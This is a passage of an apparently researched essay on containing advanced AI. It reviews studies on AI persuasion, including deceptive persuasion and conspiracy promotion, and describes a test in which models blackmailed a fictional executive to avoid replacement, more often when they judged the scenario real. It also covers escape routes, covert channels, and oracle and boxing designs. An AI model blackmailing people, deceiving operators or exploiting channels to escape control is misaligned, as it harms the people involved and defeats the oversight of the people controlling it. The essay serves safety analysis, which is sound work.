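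| Allies download a model whose weights are public | The allies' computers | The allies or the state | No |
| A government houses it in a protected site | The government's computers | The government | No |

Karnofsky's phrase "rent their own servers" could describe the first, second or fourth of these arrangements, and the differences matter. If allies secretly copy the weights, the AI has escaped no matter who legally owns the building, because its maker has lost control of a copy. If the allies are ordinary customers, they can own a factory and a bank account while the AI that advises them never leaves its maker's servers. The maker could then shut down the AI but not the factory.

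Legal ownership by human allies protects an AI in a different way than escape does. An escaped AI is hard to stop because its makers can't find its computers or can't reach them. Property that belongs to human allies may be easy to find, but the authorities need evidence and a legal reason to seize it. Karnofsky points out that the authorities might have great difficulty detecting the danger because the AI's headquarters would officially be human property. To an outsider, the operation could look like a group of people renting servers to trade on financial markets.

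This protection is also fragile. Allies can quarrel, run out of money, go to prison or change their minds, as SoundLogic did after releasing an imaginary AI. A court can order them to turn off the machines. The AI would need its allies to stay loyal, and the courts to stay unaware, until it no longer depended on either. Karnofsky suggests that a headquarters could become dangerous enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. The headquarters would then be protected by force rather than by legal ownership.

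Escape matters more when people have deployed fewer AIs. Karnofsky also considers a cautious world in which people run only a few human-level AIs and leave most of the available computers free. There, one AI might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit people to rent more. He thinks the main concern should then be any AI that can find enough security holes to get free, so the escape premise is close to right in that world. If people have already put AIs throughout the economy, they have done most of the spreading, and the AIs mainly need a safe place to prepare.

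A government in an arms race could provide that place even if the AI never escaped and had no human allies. To protect its most advanced AI from foreign attack, the government might build a fortified research site with its own power supply and staff it with people who put national advantage first. Those defences would also make it harder for anyone else to shut the AI down. The government could still turn it off, but might not dare to while a rival's AI was running. The AI would then meet the requirement of being safe from shutdown for as long as the government's fear lasted.

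## How far AI text moves people

Researchers can already test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a typical experiment, people from an online panel rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI or a person for about ten minutes, then rate their agreement again. The researchers compare the change in ratings with the change among people who chatted about a neutral topic, and report the difference in percentage points.

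### Models against people

Pooled evidence up to May 2025 shows no clear difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), with a small correction for small samples. The pooled g was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who heard from a model would be more persuaded than a random person who heard from a human about 50.6 per cent of the time.

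Although the average is near zero, the spread between the studies suggests that models are more persuasive than people in some settings and less persuasive in others. About 76 per cent of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. The newest model in the pool was Claude 3.7. When Hölbling and colleagues allowed for model, format and subject together, conversations came out well ahead of single messages, but they warn that 12 results are very few for such a calculation.

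One of the seven studies comes close to testing the "against their own interests" part of the prediction. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz with two possible answers to each question and paid them for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for steering them to an assigned answer. The assigned answer was wrong for about half the questions.

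| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | No persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed the persuader to a right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | – |
| Quiz takers followed the persuader to a wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | – |
| Correct answers when the persuader was truthful | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Correct answers when the persuader was deceptive | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

The 45.7 per cent figure overstates Claude's influence, because people without a persuader got about 30 per cent of the questions wrong anyway. The drop in correct answers is a fairer measure. Claude's deception lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15 percentage points, roughly twice the 8-point drop caused by human deception.

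Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point per question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Most of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After a quiz taker had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no real difference. People seem to learn quickly to discount what an AI says after they catch it arguing for a wrong answer. This is encouraging for an operator who reads one AI's output every day, but it helps less against an AI that gives accurate answers for months and misleads only once.

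In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did significantly better than the first experiment's human persuaders only when it was deceiving people, so a result for one model doesn't necessarily hold for another.

None of these human persuaders were experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested experts in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

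| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap slightly. Of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two experiments, none had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI came to support that position, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to people, depending on the group of debaters.

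These results make Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction look doubtful, but they don't quite refute it, because no study pitted AI against trained persuaders at getting people to act against their own interests. The debaters and canvassers were trained, but nobody in those studies was trying to make listeners do that. Quiz takers did lose money by following bad advice, but the people Claude outperformed in that study had no special training. The results also make Uuk and colleagues' rating of AI persuasion as "weakly plausible" outdated, at least for changing opinions.

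### Quantity of information

Current models persuade people by supplying a lot of information very quickly. This is much less subtle than the method imagined in early arguments about boxed AI, in which the AI studies the person guarding it until it finds exactly the right words.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest study of AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Storytelling, moral appeals and the other techniques they tried were all less persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the model information about the individual listener, which many people expected to be the main danger, added less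 than half a point on average. They estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in the 2026 experiments by holding the AI to roughly human message length and speed. The elite debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write one, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. Under the limits, the AI's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A laboratory could impose the same limits on a contained AI, but the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

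Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, asked whether a model needs to understand its listeners to persuade them. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know and want. In their game, a persuader tries to steer a target towards one of three policies by revealing some facts and withholding others. If the persuader reveals everything, the target picks a different one.

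The first target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. When persuaders had to find out what it knew and wanted, humans succeeded in 29 per cent of games and OpenAI's o3 in 6 per cent. When persuaders could see this information from the start, o3 succeeded in 65 per cent and humans in 22 per cent. People then played the target, with the information hidden again. o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of these games and humans in 34 per cent, although o3 asked about the target's knowledge or wishes less than once per game. The difference between o3's and humans' success rates could be chance, since only 184 of the 413 games in this experiment were usable.

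Gullibility alone doesn't explain why these people changed their minds. They volunteered information that the program didn't disclose, and their choices were almost never worse for them than the ones the program would have made. People were also more willing to settle on policies that suited both players.

These results weaken the objection to the persuasion version of the channel argument that a contained AI can't learn enough about a particular operator to change that person's mind, because it may not need to learn much. But an operator who has resolved to say no is more like the stubborn program than a cooperative volunteer, and o3 did badly against the program. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so current models may be much better at this.

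Training after the initial stage affects a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally large differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also had a small model that anyone can download draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the older version of GPT-4o.

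Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, in which 835 people read one-way texts. Training a small model on persuasive arguments added 0.30 standard deviations to its effect, while texts from GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones. The GPT-4o comparison suggests that a model isn't safe just because nobody trained it to persuade, since OpenAI was updating a commercial product and the new version was a good deal more persuasive.

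It would also be hard to filter persuasion out of an AI's answers, because a filter that blocked every persuasive technique would block almost every answer. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations about everyday matters such as mental health and marketing. The five models weren't told to persuade, but nearly every reply contained at least one technique on the researchers' list, compared with 63 per cent of human comments on the same questions. However, the most common technique was an appeal to logic, which good advice usually contains, and the researchers didn't measure whether the replies would have changed anyone's mind.

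### False beliefs and corrections

An AI trying to get something from an operator might have to convince them of something untrue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned each person to an AI instructed to argue for or against it.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Change when arguing against it (points) |
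|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards barely reduced its ability to mislead people, but a simple instruction to be accurate removed most of it. The model could still mislead people to some extent, because true facts can be arranged to suggest a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief in it fell by 14 points. So developers can build a model that resists being used to mislead people. This protects against a dishonest user, but it might not protect against a model with its own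 aims.

The false beliefs were easy to reverse. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the first. On average, corrections in the first experiment left people about 6 points more sceptical than when they started.

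A correction can help against a contained AI only if somebody knows it is needed. The researchers knew the AI had lied because they had told it to argue for the theory, and they gave the correction within the same session. A laboratory might not discover a lie for months. In the 2026 debating experiments, how much listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. A correction also comes too late if the operator has already released the AI.

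### From opinions to actions

The conspiracy experiments give one reason to doubt that changed beliefs lead to action. In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Claude, Gemini and Grok had increased belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they believe.

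Other actions are easier to influence. In two experiments with 14,779 people, AI raised the signing of real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). The researchers found no evidence that the AI's effects on opinions and on behaviour were correlated. Supplying information, which works well for changing opinions, did not explain the effects on behaviour. Opinion surveys are therefore a poor way to estimate how many operators would let an AI out of containment.

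In their experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but giving up to a pound to a respected charity is very different from breaking a safety rule and risking one's job.

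The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. These results make SoundLogic's change of heart after the AI-box game look less unusual. Fading on this scale would be a serious problem for an AI that relied on its operators for years. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would maintain or strengthen the effect.

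### Threats and attachment

An AI could also influence an operator without changing any of their beliefs. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail. Each model managed email for a fictional company and had a goal that conflicted with the company's new strategy. It could learn from the emails that Kyle, an executive, planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair.

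In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle 96 times. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80 times and DeepSeek-R1 79 times, but some of the 16 models rarely or never did. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Adding an instruction not to use people's private affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

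The scenario was contrived. The researchers had repeatedly revised it to make two of the Claude models misbehave, and the emails implied that honest argument had failed and that nobody else could intervene in time. In another version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested. Tests could therefore understate the problem, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results.

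All 16 models are now old, and developers can train newer ones on scenarios like this, so the rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. A newer model that never blackmailed Kyle might be safer or only better at recognising a well-known test.

Because Kyle doesn't exist, the experiment can't show whether a real person would give in. Blackmail is risky for an AI because a threat reveals that it is misaligned, and an operator who reports the threat could get it shut down. But an operator who gives in has a reason to hide it from colleagues who might otherwise intervene. The AI would also need damaging information about the operator. An email assistant may have plenty, but a laboratory can keep information about its operators' private lives from a contained AI.

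Attachment works more slowly, and the person affected may welcome it. Some users were so attached to GPT-4o that they resisted its removal and got OpenAI to bring it back, even though the model had no apparent plan to cause this. But complaining takes little effort, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep paying customers happy.

Nobody randomly assigned those users to become attached, so their campaign doesn't show how common such feelings are or how far people would go because of them. The persuasion experiments add little evidence on either question, because nearly all of them pair strangers for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages can be unusually effective between people who already have a relationship. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade but people who used it often were harder to persuade, and an operator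 who works with an AI every day could easily belong to both groups.

### From volunteers to operators

An average shift of 13 points does not mean that 13 per cent of operators would release an AI. Most participants in these experiments had no strong reason to resist. They had volunteered to chat, usually about a policy they had no power over, and nothing bad happened if they changed their minds. An operator would know that the other party was an AI, would have instructions to refuse certain requests, and could ask a colleague for advice. These differences suggest that operators would be harder to persuade.

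Other differences suggest the opposite. An operator might talk to the same AI for months, giving the AI many more chances to learn what persuades them. Future models may also be far more persuasive than the ones in these studies, as believers in the persuasion version expect. However, the estimate of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power does little to support the idea that scale alone will turn persuasion into control. The estimate comes from models available by May 2025, and it can't rule out an abrupt change in a system much more capable than any person.

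The studies also report averages, but an AI trying to get out may need to persuade only the most persuadable operator. Costello and colleagues compared the beliefs of people whom an AI had argued into a conspiracy theory with those of people it had argued out of one. They estimated a gap of about 39 points in the most persuadable quarter of participants and 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter. Screening might exclude some of the most persuadable people, but age and politics did not reliably predict who they were, and education predicted it only weakly.

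Small chances add up across many operators, just as they do over repeated conversations with one. If 1,000 operators each have a 0.1 per cent chance of giving way, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as four cases with the same average of 0.1 per cent show:

| What lies behind the 0.1 per cent average | Chance that at least one operator gives way |
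|---|---|
| One operator is certain to give way and the other 999 never would | 100% |
| Each operator independently has a 0.1 per cent chance | 63% |
| The AI has a 10 per cent chance of finding an argument that gives it a 1 per cent chance with each operator | 10% |
| The AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding an argument that works on everyone | 0.1% |

Even if researchers measured the average effect of AI text perfectly, they would still need to know how much that effect varies between operators and whether the same argument works on all of them.

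The calculation also leaves out the chance that an operator who refuses will report the AI. Suppose the AI approaches operators one at a time, and one in a hundred of those who refuse reports the attempt. If operators decide independently, each would be about ten times as likely to report the AI as to give way, so the AI would have only about a 9 per cent chance of winning someone over before the first report. It could improve its chances by making requests that don't look suspicious. If release took two people, and there were 500 pairs of operators deciding independently, the chance that both members of at least one pair would give way would be only about 0.05 per cent.

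### An experiment that would settle more

A better experiment would use people who actually operate AI systems. They would agree in advance to be tested at an unspecified time in the coming year, just as many companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. Over weeks of ordinary work, an AI would try to get them to break a real rule with harmless consequences, such as by granting access to a dummy server. Other operators would face a skilled human persuader posing as the AI, so that researchers could tell how much of the AI's success came from its own ability and how much from a weak rule. Operators who broke the rule would have to lose something, perhaps part of a bonus, and researchers would have to explain the test fully to everyone afterwards.

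The researchers would record how many operators gave in, how many reported the attempt, whether colleagues intervened and how long the persuasion lasted. They could limit the AI's speed and message length for some operators to test whether the result from the debating experiments holds for people with a reason to refuse.

Rare failures would still be hard to measure. If none of n operators is persuaded, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 operators with no failures, and most laboratories probably don't have that many. They would also need to repeat the test for each new model, and a misaligned model that recognised the test might not make its best attempt.

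## Whether a channel can be safe and still useful

Limits on speed and message length were enough to eliminate AI's lead over coached debaters. A laboratory could restrict the channel much further, letting the AI send only a single number or a choice from a menu. In the extreme case, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI buried in concrete, which is safe but useless. Their argument suggests that every gain in safety brings an equal loss of usefulness. If that is right, no useful channel is safe. But if some restrictions reduce danger much more than usefulness, a laboratory could get useful answers without giving the AI a route to takeover.

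### Counting what a channel can carry

Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A choice among n options carries at most log₂(n) bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the chosen option by repeatedly halving the list. The choice carries fewer bits if the recipient can already guess what it will be.

| What the AI may send | Most it can carry |
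|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 1.6 bits |
| One of 1,000 options | 10 bits |
| A chain of 100 amino acids | 432 bits |
| 1,000 answers, each one of 1,000 options | 9,966 bits, or about 1.2 kilobytes |

As plain text, 1.2 kilobytes is about 200 words. After a thousand answers, the AI would have sent about as much as the elite debaters typed in four messages. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* predicts that an AI limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would need considerably longer to talk its way out. It also warns that every extra question, and every extra digit in an answer, gives the AI more room to hide a message.

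The count has to include everything the AI can vary. If it can answer yes or no at any second within a minute, it has 120 options instead of two, and can send almost 7 bits. Security engineers call an unintended route like this a covert channel. *Covert Channels*, a paper by Moskowitz and Kang (1994) of the US Naval Research Laboratory, showed that even a correct figure for capacity can mislead. Capacity is usually a long-run rate, such as bits per second. Suppose the first bit takes one second to send, the second takes two, the third four, and so on. The average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet four bits get through in 15 seconds, enough to pick one of 16 options. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a separate limit for short messages, based on their length, how long they take to send and how accurately they arrive.

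Even an exact count of the bits an AI sends doesn't measure the harm they could do. The count shows how many answers the AI could choose from, but the damage depends on what people do after each answer. If a general asks an AI whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, a wrong one-bit answer could start a war. If an AI recommends one treatment from a list of 1,000 and only one of them is deadly, picking that one takes no more bits than picking any other.

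A narrow channel is much better protection against persuasion than against bad advice. An AI that can send only ten bits can't flatter an operator, invent a threat or build up an argument over several hours. It also can't send a new design unless people keep asking for more bits. A user who asks "Is the next bit of the program a 1?" a thousand times will end up with a 125-byte program, even though each answer stays within the ten-bit limit.

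### What narrowing costs

Moskowitz and Kang also give an example in which making a system safer makes it less useful. In a secure database, 15 users must all approve a change before it goes through. A hostile program with access to secrets can leak them by vetoing some changes and approving others, since the person who requested each change learns whether it went through. The system can obscure this signal by adding random vetoes, but these also block legitimate changes.

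If each user vetoes at random 10 per cent of the time, the leak falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest user then needs 4.9 attempts on average to get a change approved. The random vetoes therefore cut the leak by 85 per cent and the system's speed by almost as much, 79 per cent.

For another kind of leak, Moskowitz and Kang found a remedy that sacrifices much less performance. A program that receives secret-level messages can leak information to a less trusted sender by varying how quickly it acknowledges them. Their "pump" sits between the two, stores each message and sends the acknowledgement itself, after a random delay centred on the receiver's recent average response time. The sender learns very little from the delay, and messages still move at about the normal speed.

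A laboratory could do something similar by releasing an AI's answers only on the hour, regardless of when the AI finished them. This would remove the signal in the timing, though people would have to wait a little longer. The laboratory should close every route that nobody needs, because doing so is easy. But the hardest part of the problem is the answers themselves, which it can't treat the same way because they are what people want from the AI.

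### An oracle that gains nothing from being read

A laboratory could also try to remove the AI's reasons for giving a harmful answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, made very pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Release would bring it more reward than anything else, so it would always pick that answer if it could choose freely.

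Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads what it wrote. Suppose that people want to know a company's share price in three months:

1. The oracle writes down its forecast, which nobody can see yet.
2. A random process decides whether to hide the forecast permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and it happens rarely.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the forecast.
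4. If there is an erasure, no person ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits three months, compares it with the real price and gives the oracle its reward.

The formula for the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule under which the oracle does best by reporting its expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If the price turns out to be 100, a forecast of 99 loses 1 point and a forecast of 90 loses 100.

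This removes the incentive to manipulate readers. A manipulative answer works only if somebody reads it, and in that case the reward is zero whatever the answer was. The oracle can earn a reward only by being accurate when nobody reads its answer. Since it can't tell in advance when that will be, it has to be accurate every time.

The design assumes that the oracle optimizes only for this reward, that it can't predict or influence the erasure, and that it can't fool the automatic scorer. Staff must also resist the obvious temptation to respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first may forecast a world in which people have read the second one's answer, and its forecast would no longer be independent of how people react to an oracle's answer.

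Even when everything works, the answers describe what would happen if nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a forecast, it influenced investors and customers, and the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 after people saw a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the forecasts nobody saw, but not for the ones people saw.

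The oracle also learns slowly. If erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, it takes 100,000 questions on average to get 1,000 scored answers. A more serious limitation is that a machine must be able to score the answers without help. A machine can do this for share prices and weather, so the counterfactual oracle keeps most of the value of forecasts. But it gives up most of the value of the inventions that Alice's employers want, because after an erasure somebody or something would have to build and test the unread design, which could then do harm without anybody reading it.

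### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" can only choose from a list that people have judged safe. It would still prefer the answer that gets it released, but that answer isn't on the list. For a question about which share will do best next week, the list would contain the companies, and the reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

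The list limits what the oracle can say, but it could still spread a dangerous message over many answers. To remove the incentive to do so, each answer must be rewarded separately, and the oracle must not care about anything that happens after its reward. Running several oracles at once brings the problem back. Suppose that people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 options, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. They would have checked 64 short messages, but not the 1,024 combinations, one of which might be a message that gets both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose marking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, which is possible only if people can tell whether half an answer is right.

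The list also fails when an answer can make itself true. An oracle rewarded for naming the best-performing share might name one that investors will rush to buy because the oracle named it. Their buying would then raise the price and make the answer correct.

People can judge a low-bandwidth oracle's answers themselves, so it can be useful for work that no automatic scorer could assess. For example, it could recommend one research project from a list. The laboratory would fund that project and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Since people wrote the list, the oracle can't propose a project that nobody had thought of. But choosing well among known options is a large part of what managers, doctors and investors do, so a ten-bit answer can be worth a lot of money.

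### Locking the operator in

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an AI that can write at greater length because it has nothing to gain outside its sealed room. The AI, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in that room, alongside a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door moves, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

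BoMAI chooses its words only to earn reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then its rewards are fixed, so persuading the operator to copy its files or buy it a factory would earn it no more reward. The design removes the incentive to seek power outside, whereas the AI-box game relied on the gatekeeper's willpower.

But BoMAI has to learn this about its situation from experience, and it might instead come to think that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. It could then expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory before, the mistaken belief fits BoMAI's experience as well as the correct one does.

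Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, needing ten extra cells cuts the weight by a factor of ten billion. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the room. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the chance that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 100 per cent.

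The proof assumes that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers, that the dangerous models need more memory, that no information leaves the closed room, and that nobody tampers with the computer. It establishes safety only in the long run, not by any particular date. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody can test this on BoMAI, because running it would require simulating the entire world many times over.

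BoMAI could also try to blackmail the operator by threatening damage outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

A more ordinary problem is that BoMAI is rewarded for convincing the operator, who may not be able to tell a convincing answer from a correct one. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the fault later and try again, perhaps by asking BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. They seem too relaxed about accidents, since a convincing but faulty vaccine could kill many people even if the AI that designed it wasn't seeking power. But such an accident would not be part of a plan, so the design could still protect well against takeover.

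The locked room also makes it harder to judge an answer. An operator can't run a clinical trial before opening the door, so the reward has to depend on how good a drug looks on the screen. The counterfactual oracle's answers are scored against real outcomes, but no one may read the answers that are scored. A laboratory that used the two designs for different questions would lose less usefulness than one that used the same design for every question, which is a good reason to doubt that safety always requires giving up the same amount of usefulness.

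All these incentives work only on an AI that wants the reward its designers chose. The agent rewarded for collecting coins learned to go to a coin's usual place instead. If a misaligned AI wants influence in ten years, a reward of zero today won't stop it from writing a manipulative answer. The fixed list is the only safeguard here that doesn't depend on the AI's motives, because it blocks every message that isn't on it. But people have to know which answers are safe to put on it.

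### No program can vet every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can do that checking in every case. Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of working out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can solve it. If one existed, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

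The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and does nothing harmful if T runs forever.
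4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program. It follows that no single procedure can always contain it by allowing everything harmless and blocking everything harmful. Some writers draw a stronger conclusion. In April 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argued from the same kind of mathematics that sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable.

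The theorem is correct, but it only rules out a procedure that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve aren't arbitrary.

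Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can prove things about restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think such restrictions would rule out the work people most want from a superintelligence, on epidemics, poverty and climate change. Their theorem doesn't establish this claim about usefulness. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) also noted that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, but doubted that the same practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

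In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no procedure can vet every AI and propose building AIs from parts already proved safe. They also point out that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always stops. In principle, people could test it on every possible input, but there are about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs of 1,000 bits, so nobody could ever finish.

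Their more practical suggestion is a filter. Another program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with one it is known to accept. The filtered system's output therefore always satisfies the judge, whatever the network inside is like. Melo and colleagues admit that the main difficulty is writing the judge. Nobody has a program that can recognise harm to people, and this problem does not depend on Turing's proof about halting.

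A laboratory can work around the theorem by running only programs it has proved safe. Its checker would approve a program only after finding a proof, and would reject it if it found none within a fixed time. If the proofs and the definition of safety are sound, the checker would never approve a harmful program. But it would have to reject some harmless ones, because the theorem rules out a checker that approves every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. Perfect safety therefore reduces usefulness, though the theorem doesn't establish by how much. The loss could be close to nothing if the rejected programs are mostly ones nobody would want to run.

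### Answers that people can check without trusting the AI

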